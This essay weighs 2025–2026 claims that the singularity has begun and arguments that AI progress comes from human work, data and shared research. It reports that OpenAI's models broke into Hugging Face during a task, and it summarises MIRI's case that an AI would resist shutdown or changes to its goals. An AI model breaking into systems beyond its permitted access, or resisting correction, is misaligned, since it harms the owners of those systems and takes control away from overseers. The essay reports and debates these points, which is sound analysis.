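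## The singularity as a gradual change already under way

Most people who say that the singularity has arrived mean that a long change is under way, not that machines have permanently escaped human control. Vinge allowed for this in 2005 with his "soft takeoff", but the version that caught on came twenty years later from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

### The gentle singularity

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog on 10 June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. He thought humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, and that so far this felt much less weird than it should. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises the feedback loops he described. AI speeds up research, the research produces better AI and robots, and these build the infrastructure for still more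 powerful AI. In his account, each new ability soon becomes routine, so everything does not change on a single day. Altman also predicted that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, in a passage that Absolutely Agentic's *WTF is the Gentle Singularity?* mocks.

Altman was careful about how far these loops had progressed. According to Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, he called them a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished this from an AI system that updates its own code with no human help. Nine days later, Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, dropped that distinction and explained Altman's event horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself. The word "larval" is also less cautious than it looks, because it implies that the loops will mature unless something stops them. A loop in which AI helps its makers may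 never become one that runs without them.

The event horizon metaphor describes a change that is both gradual and irreversible. A person falling into a large enough black hole feels nothing unusual at the horizon but can never get back out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same comparison in 2026, in remarks quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, to argue that people may be unable to tell when they have entered the singularity. However, an astronaut who knows a black hole's mass can calculate where its horizon lies. Altman gave no equivalent quantity for AI, so his readers couldn't check whether humanity had passed the horizon.

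### The announcements of 2026

Others had already made similar claims. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* mentions a June 2023 New York Times report that Silicon Valley was confronting the idea that the singularity had arrived. In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, posted on X that the world had entered it and that "2026 is the year of Singularity." On 20 May Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, said after Google's annual developer conference that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". He called the latest AI agents a dress rehearsal. Marcus, who rejects the other announcements, considers Hassabis's claim safer.

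OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The next day Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity", in reply to a post about recent advances in AI that included the break-in. On 25 July Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, also reports, "This is the moment." He expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". (Shivam describes Musk as endorsing Altman's framing, but Musk's post came three days earlier.)

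Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest version of this view on 17 October, in a lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. He told an audience of economists and bankers, "The singularity is here," and published the text as *Import AI 477* (2026). Five months earlier, in *Import AI 458* (2026), he had written only that people "might soon be able to build" an AI smart enough to develop its own successor.

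Musk returned to the subject on 22 November, two days after Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The commentator Liv Boeree had joked that a nineteenth-century question about the zeros of a function now affected the value of a trillion-dollar company. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk replied on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity".

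These speakers don't all mean the same thing by "singularity". Altman means a gradual change, driven by machines that help to improve machines. Clark also means a gradual change, but he defines it as AI speeding up science and technology until people struggle to keep up, which adds a limit to human understanding. Hassabis places the main event in the future. Musk treats the singularity as the arrival of superintelligence in his November post, but didn't define it in his July post. None of them refers to a curve that reaches infinity.

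### The argument and its missing premise

Clark's lecture comes closest to a complete argument, which runs roughly as follows.

1. AI has passed a threshold of capability and can now do work at the frontier of science.
2. AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI.
3. When AI speeds up its own improvement, the singularity has begun.
4. Therefore the singularity has begun.

Clark supports the first premise by citing AI's part in solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which carried a million-dollar prize, and the Jacobian conjecture. He also mentions AI-designed viruses, drug candidates, and systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He considers it most important that most of this work used the same underlying technology, so progress in one field is likely to bring progress in others. The premise is secure for mathematics and programming but less so for medicine, where a promising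 molecule may still fail in patients.

The second premise is also sound. Clark says Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Even METR's much lower estimate, that AI has made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, would be enough to support the premise.

Shivam also cites the time between Anthropic's major models, which fell from 444 days to 186 and then to 73, but this evidence is weaker. The decline slowed, and the average in 2026 was about 60 days. If the intervals had kept shrinking at the earlier rate, the company would have released infinitely many models in the seven weeks after the 73-day interval. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster.

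The third premise is the weak one. Engineers have used computers to design better computer chips since the 1970s, so if any feedback of this kind is enough, the singularity began half a century ago. If only a feedback loop without people counts, it hasn't begun, because people still choose most of the research problems and judge the results. The argument works only with a threshold between these two, and there isn't one in any of the announcements.

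In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, given in Seoul in July 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described a wide range of things that people could call recursive self-improvement. At one end, a language model suggests many small changes to a system, and software tests them and keeps those that work. Programs have done similar things for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world.

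In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026), two South African experts, Sidley and Rosman, both took recursive self-improvement as the test but reached opposite conclusions. The test has no set threshold, which helps explain how they could disagree even if they had the same evidence.

Other critics set a high standard for what counts as a singularity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that even Altman believed his own announcement, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but said that current models lack continual learning. He compared working with one to having a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter similarly argue in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the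 AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that AI cannot yet learn as it works or make itself smarter.

That is a weakness in today's models, but it doesn't refute the second premise, because the improvement can happen between models. A model that learns nothing while it works can still write the code that trains its successor, and the successor starts with whatever improvements that code produced.

The Hugging Face break-in raises the separate issue of whether people still control AI. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a true singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. OpenAI's models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and the company could still shut them down. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed poor isolation of the test. James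 Barrat, who has long warned about advanced AI, countered that AI had already "slipped from our control". This dispute matters a great deal if the singularity means a loss of control, but it has little bearing on Altman's claim, because AI could speed up AI research while remaining fully under human control.

### LeCun's reply to Musk

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk the same day that if superintelligence had arrived, it was "a rather strange kind". He wrote that nobody had level-5 autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself in all conditions. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while Musk's companies have billions of hours of training data. Robots also can't match what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

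NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes a reply that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is fair, but 17 years contain about 100,000 waking hours, and a billion hours is still ten thousand times as many. Another person pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers and called them superhuman drivers. They may be superhuman on the roads where they operate, but level 5 requires a car to drive on every road in all weather.

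LeCun is right that one proof can't establish superintelligence in the usual sense, particularly when a mathematician chose the approach. His examples are much weaker against Clark's argument, because they involve skills like driving that AI research rarely requires.

In the same week, *Fortune* ran a package titled "Welcome to the Singularity", which included *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of six views. None of them says whether the singularity has begun, and in the package's title the term is little more than a name for the age of AI and its problems. Altman is nervous about people who think they have solved the problem of giving AI good values, and asks whose values those would be. Dario Amodei describes how Anthropic encourages Claude to see itself as an ethical person. Kurzweil sees putting language into machines as a way for humans to expand who they are,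 while the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that someone who merges with AI may not survive the process. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks many researchers will soon take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says AIs are not conscious and must stay that way.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to transform society gradually, but they don't consider this a singularity. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in AI Snake Oil in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will spread slowly, as those of earlier inventions did. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

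In one account, AI affects the economy in four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products from them, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit. The last stage takes decades. When electricity arrived, factory owners tried replacing their central steam engine with an electric power source and left the rest of the factory unchanged, which worked badly. They took forty years to discover that they could put power wherever they needed it and rearrange the building around the assembly line.

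Software shows the same delay. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did the coding instantly and nothing else changed, projects would finish only 1.5 times as fast. Reliability is another obstacle. An agent that scores 70 per cent might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, which would be useful, or it might fail unpredictably at any task, which would be much less useful. Most benchmarks don't distinguish the two. Narayanan's team found that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose dramatically, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

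In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. The predictions do differ, and they matter more than the choice of word.

| Question | Gradual singularity | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI transform science and the economy? | Within years | Over decades |
| What mainly sets the pace? | AI's own ability, which feeds on itself | Trials, laws, organisations and habits |
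| What happens if AI builds its own successor? | Progress speeds up in most fields | Models improve, but jobs and institutions change slowly |
| Will AI far outdo people at most mental work? | Yes | No, because people will use AI too |

Medicine is a practical example of the first two rows. Clark expects AI-driven science to make people healthier, and AI has already helped design drugs that are now in trials. Narayanan points out that trials can take 10 to 15 years and need thousands of patients. On his timetable, a drug that AI discovers tomorrow might reach pharmacies around 2040.

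The last row can be tested too, for example in forecasting competitions. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The writer Scott Alexander, who expects superintelligence soon, replied that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on training and tools, and that forecasters with simple software already extract most of the useful information in the data.

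Their view of self-improvement has shifted. In the 2025 guide they said that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and that the framework would hold even if it were achieved. By July 2026 Narayanan thought it was achievable in the laboratory, and said the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement, made the future unlike the past. This is a substantial concession, because the framework no longer rules out a singularity. He still argued that self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence are separate, and that none of them implies another.

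He and Kapoor have also tested how close AI is to doing research alone. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. In this very small sample, the agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions themselves.

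Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. Four months later, Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is evidence against his claim, although proofs are the kind of checkable work he expected AI to do well.

### What would show that it has not begun?

A change can be real without having a first moment. Nobody can name the second at which dawn begins, but the word is still useful because there are times when dawn has clearly begun and times, such as midnight, when it clearly has not. The gentle singularity has hardly any clear cases in which it has not begun. Altman predicted that daily life would stay normal, so both a normal daily life and an astonishing advance in AI would count as signs of it. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that each new capability could be another sign.

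Narayanan and Kapoor's central thesis is also somewhat hard to test. They describe it as almost tautological, and wrote in 2025 that even if a breakthrough were announced the next day, it should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis. Their forecasts about elections and persuasion are valuable because they could turn out to be wrong.

The claim that the singularity "has begun" is also partly a prediction. If progress stopped early, people might still say that a singularity had begun, but not that a gentle one had taken place. Altman and Clark are predicting that present progress will lead to something far larger, and events up to 2026 can't confirm that on their own. The ordinariness of life doesn't refute it either, since even hyperbolic growth starts slowly, but growth that was about to level off could look just as mild.

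Supporters could fix this by stating what would change their minds. Clark says AI will now speed up science as a whole, after decades of falling research productivity. If medicine and materials science are advancing no faster by the early 2030s than before, he will have been wrong. Altman's remark about March 2028 offers an earlier test. If AI is still doing only a small part of OpenAI's research then, the loop will have developed more slowly than he expected.

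The gradual sense keeps only part of the original idea. Ulam and Vinge both described a break with the past, and Vinge expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution. Altman's picture of people still loving their families and swimming in lakes is close to the opposite. Clark quotes Vinge's line about discarding our models, but he also tells his audience what to expect in the coming years, and that forecast can be good only if their models still work.

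The gradual version of the singularity still involves self-reinforcing improvement that ends in superintelligence. This is a large claim, and it separates Altman from Narayanan and Kapoor. Without it, a gradual singularity is the same as what they call normal technology.

### The interests of those who announce it

Most of the people announcing the singularity sell AI. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regard such claims as marketing, and that predictions of humanlike AI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements sound like pitches. When Clark spoke in Bangkok, Anthropic was about five weeks from selling shares to the public, and a draft of its prospectus had already leaked, as Zvi noted in *AI #188*. Clark acknowledged in his newsletter that he both narrates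 AI's progress and helps cause it.

Political interests are less clear. Describing the singularity as gentle may reassure voters who would otherwise want strict limits. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince people that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. But announcing a historic break gives governments a reason to intervene. In the same month as Altman's podcast, more than 1,100 researchers, many of them at the leading companies, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development in case that became necessary.

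A chief executive who has an interest in announcing the singularity may still be right. But if he would announce it whether or not it had come, his statement is no evidence either way, and the claim has to be checked independently.

Statements against the speaker's own interest are more informative. Anthropic has written that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" and that its models still lag well behind people in choosing their own goals. Musk's November post celebrated the work of a competitor's model. People also reveal what they believe by changing jobs. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is leaving with several colleagues to start a company that aims to automate machine-learning research. Their move suggests that they sincerely expect AI to do such work, though sincere people have made poor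 forecasts about AI since the 1950s.

The doubters have interests too. LeCun left Meta to found a company developing a different kind of AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their essay into a book.

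## People, companies and shared research as explanations of AI progress

Jaron Lanier, Yarden Katz and David Donoho attribute much of AI's apparent progress to what people do, whereas most people who announce the singularity describe AI as the cause of its own progress. Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, points to the people whose work AI learns from. Katz, who was at Harvard Medical School when he wrote, points to companies that gave the name "AI" to work they already wanted to sell. Donoho, the statistician who doubted that deep learning alone explained the jump of 2012, points to researchers sharing data and code.

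### Lanier's case from machine translation

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) responded to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who had recently called AI a threat to human existence. He objected to the belief that AI algorithms add up to a new creature, not to the algorithms themselves. He had been chief scientist of a company that Google bought for its work on face recognition, and he called the field wonderful.

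Lanier's main example is the switch in machine translation from rules to data. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere collected a vast number of real translations and matched new documents against them phrase by phrase. The results were clumsy but usable.

1. A translation service works only because human translators have supplied examples.
2. It keeps needing fresh ones, because news, references and slang change every day. Companies therefore gather examples daily from millions of translators, who don't know about it.
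3. The companies do not pay these translators.
4. They can avoid paying because they present the service as an independent mind, often with a name such as Siri or Cortana, which hides the people behind it.
5. An economy that treats more and more of its contributors this way cannot last.

He concludes that the myth of an artificial mind does harm even when the technology does good.

Lanier anticipates the reply that new technology always ruins somebody, as the car ruined the makers of buggy whips. He says that drivers no longer needed whips, but the translation service still needs translators. Another reply is that translators get free online services in return. Lanier answers that a free service doesn't help a musician who falls ill and misses a night's pay, and that people invented employment, savings and property because nobody can earn every day.

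The first premise still holds for systems that learn from text, but the second has weakened. Donoho points out that anyone can now translate between certain Pacific island and central African languages, although hardly anybody speaks both. No large stock of translations exists for such a pair, so the system must combine what it has learned from other languages. People still wrote the text, but most of them were not translators, and the service depends much less on a daily supply of phrases matched with their translations.

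The fourth premise is the weakest, because the myth isn't needed to explain why companies didn't pay. Lanier himself says that musicians, photographers and investigative journalists suffered in the same way as translators, yet they lost income to copying and free distribution without anyone presenting a website as a mind. Search engines also profit from other people's pages, and few users think of a search engine as a person. Companies had simpler reasons not to pay, since the law did not clearly require it and nobody knew how to measure each person's share. The myth may still make non-payment easier to defend.

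Lanier was right about the direction of translators' incomes. In an early 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British trade union, 36 per cent of translators said they had lost work to generative AI.

He also questioned how much knowledge some of these systems contain. A shop's recommendation engine learns from what customers choose, but they choose largely from what the engine has shown them. To measure taste, it would need data from customers it had never influenced; otherwise it learns only which suggestions work. Google's flu estimates had the same problem, because its own suggestions probably changed what people searched for.

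Lanier briefly objects to forecasts of a singularity. Some people infer from accelerating progress that scientists will soon understand the brain. He replies that knowing your acceleration doesn't give you an arrival time unless you also know the distance. That is a good answer to anyone who predicts a date by extending a curve, but it gives no reason to think the distance is long.

### The replies of 2014

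Edge, the website that published the talk, listed eighteen respondents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, answered several of them in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014).

The physicist Lee Smolin wrote that people who worried about a singularity seemed to offer only a prediction based on Moore's law. MIRI replied that its case did not rest on that law, and that many of its researchers expected human-level AI later than the leading AI scientists did. In a survey, the median year by which those scientists saw a 50% chance of human-level AI had been 2050.

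The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that intelligence does not involve wanting to dominate anyone. MIRI agreed, but said that a machine could be dangerous without that desire. If its only goal were to calculate digits of pi, it would still do better with more computers and with nobody able to switch it off. Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired*, could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. MIRI answered that a machine is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Kelly also wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision that its creators regretted. MIRI pointed to the automated trading programs that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital before any person could react.

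Stuart Russell gave a warning example from September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it doesn't help predict which supposedly impossible things will happen soon.

These exchanges are about danger and don't address Lanier's economic arguments. MIRI objected to one of his own arguments. Lanier had imagined cheap 3D-printed drones killing people, sent by terrorists in one case and by an AI in the other. He said the drones were the problem in both cases and the AI hardly mattered. MIRI compared this to saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands rather than their intelligence.

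MIRI has the stronger argument. Controls on drones would help against attackers who rely on them, but a capable planner looks for whatever its opponents forgot to guard. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026 using only network access, without drones or robots.

### From a claim about machines to advice about them

In April 2023, Lanier applied his argument to GPT-4 in *There Is No A.I.*, an article in The New Yorker. He described the model as something like a version of Wikipedia with much more data, combined using statistics. He considered it a new form of social collaboration and an achievement worth celebrating.

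In 2014 he had said that AI did not exist and that the idea was a fraud, or at least badly constructed. Now he said only that "we can't be sure" whether colleagues who expected a deeper intelligence were wrong. He recommended calling the software a tool because people who think of it that way will manage it better. In an interview with UnHerd the following month, he said that he was "not anti-doomist" and that people could confuse themselves into extinction with their own code.

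This may be good advice whatever the machines turn out to be, so it is not evidence of what they will be able to do. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a response to an earlier Lanier essay, Kurzweil had complained that once AI reaches a goal, people stop counting it as AI. Lanier's later view is open to a stronger version of this complaint, because if every success is a collaboration among the people who supplied the data, no success could count as evidence of a new intelligence.

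"A collaboration of humans" describes where Claude's mathematical ability came from, but it leaves out what Claude did with that ability in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude learned mathematics from people, and Lanier would rightly want them to have credit, but the key steps that it supplied were not in any book. Human mathematicians also learn from books, and nobody describes their proofs as collages of their teachers' work.

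Lanier maintained this argument in 2026 and drew other conclusions from it. In a podcast quoted in TechRadar's *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI*, he said that however autonomous an AI is, "some human has to be responsible for what it does". Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports a lecture in which he compared training data to the sources of a scientific paper. Scientists cite one another partly out of fairness, but also because a claim without a history is hard to check.

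He also thinks the best way to explain a model is through the people in its data. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) summarises his view that anyone who opened the black box would find only people and their work. If a chatbot turns nasty, for example, its makers might discover that it was imitating a soap opera, and could then adjust the data.

Researchers can partly trace a model's answers to its training data. In 2023, a team at Anthropic estimated which training passages had most influenced particular answers by models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence was usually spread over many passages, and in larger models the most influential ones tended to share the answer's theme rather than its wording. Such tracing can show where a behavior came from, but when thousands of passages each contributed slightly, a list of who wrote them does little to explain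 it.

### What the contributors receive

Lanier's remedy is "data dignity", meaning that digital work stays connected to the people who want to be known for making it. If a parent asked for an animated film in which their children meet talking cats in a world of oil paint, the system would identify the painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers whose work mattered most to the result, and it might pay them. The billions of people who only helped teach the model grammar would get nothing, at least at first, though unions and similar groups could later bargain on behalf of more contributors. Existential Hope's *The best AI future nobody is talking about* presents data dignity as Lanier's alternative to a universal basic income. He hopes for new classes of creative people "instead of new classes of obsolete people".

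A rough calculation shows why he starts with a few important contributors. Suppose that a company sets aside a billion dollars a year for everyone whose text is in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, the size that Meta used for Llama 3, and divides it by length. A book of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens, so its author would receive

$1,000,000,000 × 125,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = $8.33

a year. The author of a 400-word web page would get about three cents.

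AI companies already pay for a great deal of data, but mostly when they can't copy it. Katz's paper describes how Google trained a program to write captions for photographs. Some of the training captions were written by paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and others came from people who had simply posted their pictures on the photo site Flickr. Google also paid Mechanical Turk workers to judge the program's captions. These workers agreed with one another only 65 per cent of the time, and the researchers averaged their scores.

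Pay varies widely among people who produce data for AI. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter. By October 2025, Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write and grade exercises for AI, said it was paying them an average of $85 an hour. The difference reflects how hard the workers are to replace more than how much their work improves the model.

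This market supports Lanier's first premise, since companies would not spend such sums on people they didn't need. But it counts against his fourth, because the companies that sell the most lifelike assistants also spend heavily on human work. Presenting a machine as a mind does not stop a company from paying for that work. Whether the company needs permission to use the work matters more.

Authors and publishers have been trying to make AI companies ask permission before training on their books. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on whether training on books without permission was fair use, an exception to copyright in American law. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that its library of pirated books was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had made the wrong arguments, but he wrote that such copying would often be illegal.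 The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion and that the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

The settlement covers nearly half a million books, at about $3,000 each before lawyers' fees, but it does not establish what Lanier wants. Anthropic paid because it had taken the books from pirate sites. If it had bought and scanned them, Alsup's ruling would have allowed the training without further payment. The amount is also the same for each book, regardless of how much the model learned from it. At $3,000 per book, 15 trillion tokens of text would cost $360 billion.

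On 29 September 2026, a US appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, when it used them to train a competing search tool. This decision is closer to Lanier's complaint, because Westlaw's editors resemble his translators: ROSS relied on their work to build a product that could take their employer's customers. But according to The Rio Times, the court distinguished the ROSS tool from generative AI, so the decision does not settle whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Authors Alliance reported in November that the combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending.

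Some AI companies have paid for permission to train on people's work. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 per book to let an AI company train on it for three years, and kept the same amount for itself. Such deals help people who have a publisher and a recognisable work to sell, but not a translator whose sentences are scattered over thousands of web pages.

### Katz's relabelling thesis

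Lanier argues that a myth hides the workers. Katz (2017), in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, argued that companies had deliberately promoted this myth. He wrote that large technology companies had been advertising the statistical analysis of very large data sets as "big data", and then renamed it "artificial intelligence".

Katz searched Factiva, a database of news and other publications, for mentions of "artificial intelligence" and "big data" in each year from 1980 to 2016. He searched all its academic and media sources, and then *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* alone. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" surged in the mid-1980s and began rising again in the late 2000s, most sharply in 2013. "Big data" had already become popular by then. Katz also found that the share of papers mentioning artificial intelligence at NIPS, a leading machine learning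 conference, roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015.

Katz then listed eleven academics whom companies had recruited to run AI laboratories. Six went to Google, two to Uber, and one each to Apple, Facebook and Amazon. One of the six at Google also worked for Twitter. All eleven had published at NIPS, with between 5 and 58 papers each. Katz took this as a sign that the companies had hired specialists in statistical data analysis and called the result AI. Facebook, Google and Twitter were already funding the conference.

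The counts show when the words became fashionable but are less informative about why. They can't distinguish a new product from an old one with a new name. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, just before the steepest rise, and we would expect more talk of AI in 2013 under both Katz's account and the usual one, in which a technical advance attracted attention. The charts also show the number of mentions, not the share of everything published. Their scale, on which each step up is a tenfold increase, makes it easy to compare rates of growth but hard to see how much more common one phrase was than the other.

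The list of academics has a similar weakness. A company that wanted the best people in neural networks would have hired Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun whatever it called the field. Katz chose people who had gone to companies, so the list can't show how they differed from those the companies passed over. To show relabelling, he would have needed to follow particular products and show that the label changed while the software stayed the same.

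In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found no evidence that AI mattered to the business in about 40 per cent of them. The popularity of the term attracted many firms that made no real use of the technology, but AI did matter to the other 60 per cent.

Katz knew there was a technical explanation but thought it insufficient. He borrowed a point from Seymour Papert, an AI pioneer who had watched neural networks become fashionable in the 1980s. Papert accepted that faster computers were part of the reason, but he thought the networks also appealed to people who liked behaviourism, the school of psychology that explains behaviour by rewards and punishments. Katz saw the same appeal in reinforcement learning, which may explain why researchers favoured the method but not why it worked.

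### What has become of Katz's judgements about AI

Katz wrote that the systems then called AI "aren't in danger of approaching human thought". Several of his reasons have not lasted.

Katz repeated the criticism that DeepMind's program for playing Atari video games had needed the equivalent of 38 days of play, while a person with two hours of practice could beat it at games that required planning. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched human testers on a standard set of Atari games after two hours of play. He also said there was no reason to expect AlphaGo to cope with a board of a different size. A later program, KataGo, uses one network for many board sizes.

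He had a point about brittleness, though. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat the Go program KataGo in 14 games out of 15 with a trick that another program had discovered. The trick would not have fooled a decent human player. A system can therefore be far better than people at a game and still have gaps in its understanding that no strong human player would have.

Katz's most striking examples are photographs captioned by a Google program. It described Palestinians at an Israeli checkpoint as people standing on a "snow covered slope", and Ruby Bridges, a six-year-old Black girl walking to a newly desegregated school in 1960 with federal marshals, as "a group of men standing next to each other". Katz argued that more captioned pictures would not fix this, because history matters in such scenes, not visual categories.

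He may have been right about captioned pictures, but developers now train models on text and images together, so the models can connect a girl, marshals and a school with what people have written about segregation. The Bridges photograph is now a poor test because it is famous and a model may simply recognise it. A private photograph of a tense scene would be a better test.

Katz quoted one of the extravagant promises of the time, AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 claim that AI could automate almost anything a person does in under a second. AI can now do tasks that, by METR's measure, take people hours. Ng's claim was too strong for physical skills but much too modest for work at a computer.

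Other arguments in the paper do not depend on how capable AI is. Katz objected to averaging the Mechanical Turk workers' scores because a person in Ramallah may see a checkpoint differently from a person in London, and averaging treats their disagreement as noise. He also warned that talk of superhuman machines was distracting from surveillance, and would give companies an excuse to measure and rank more of life, including science. This worry becomes more serious as AI systems improve, since institutions will be more willing to hand decisions to software that works.

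### Donoho's shared research

Donoho, unlike Katz, thinks that something fundamental has changed. He accepts that progress in machine learning has been dramatic and denies only that a mysterious power inside the machines explains it. He thinks people who speak of an "AI Singularity" have noticed the speed and misidentified the source. (He also gives Kurzweil's date for the singularity as about 2030, when it is 2045.)

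He attributes this progress to a way of working he calls frictionless reproducibility, which combines three practices. Researchers share their data, share their code in a form that lets anyone rerun the whole experiment exactly, and compete on a common task with an agreed score and a public ranking. None of these practices is new, but he argues that by the early 2020s online services had removed most of the effort they required. A researcher who hears of a result can rerun the experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. If it does, everyone else can start from the improved version.

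He supports this by asking what happens when one practice is missing.

| Missing practice | What researchers cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | Test their methods on the same material | Clinical research with confidential patient records |
| Shared code | Build directly on each other's methods | The $1 million Netflix contest of 2009 |
| A scored competition | Agree on a task and measure progress at it | Studies that publish data and code but set no task |

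Machine learning adopted all three practices most fully, and Donoho says this is why it moved fastest. He expects any field that adopts them to speed up too. He describes a contest to find subgroups of patients in simulated drug trials, which drew over a hundred competitors, and another to reconstruct chemical measurements from partial data. These cases show that other fields can adopt the practices, but he doesn't give rates of progress before and after, which he would need to support his theory.

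Progress in protein folding is harder for him to explain. Biologists have held a regular contest to predict the shapes of proteins since 1994, with a common task and independent scoring. Progress was slow for most of that time, and the great leap came in 2020 with DeepMind's AlphaFold. The contest was clearly useful, because it proved how good AlphaFold was. But the leap came from a new method and a rich company, and other researchers could not build on the code until DeepMind released it the following year.

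Growth in computing power is another possible explanation besides sharing. Donoho estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times more computing power than when smartphones arrived, and treats this as the background that made sharing easy. But scaling laws show that models improve with more computation even when the method stays the same. Sharing and computing power grew over the same years, so it is impossible to tell from the field's overall speed which mattered more.

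### Closed laboratories as a test

AI progress did not slow when the leading laboratories stopped sharing details of their best models, and by METR's measure it sped up. If open sharing drives progress, there should have been a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before Donoho's paper, without disclosing its size, its training data or how it was trained. The other leading American companies have since withheld similar details of their best models.

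Donoho could reply that the practices survive inside the companies. A large laboratory has thousands of researchers who use the same data and code and compare results on the same internal tests, so their research may be more frictionless than public research ever was. This is plausible, but it changes the theory, because rapid feedback among many researchers would then be the cause of speed, and openness would be only one way to get that feedback.

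The companies also still draw on public work. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind current language models, in 2017. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not reveal how it had trained the model. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described its method, and within weeks other groups reproduced parts of that method on small models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model anyone could download was about three months behind the best closed one.

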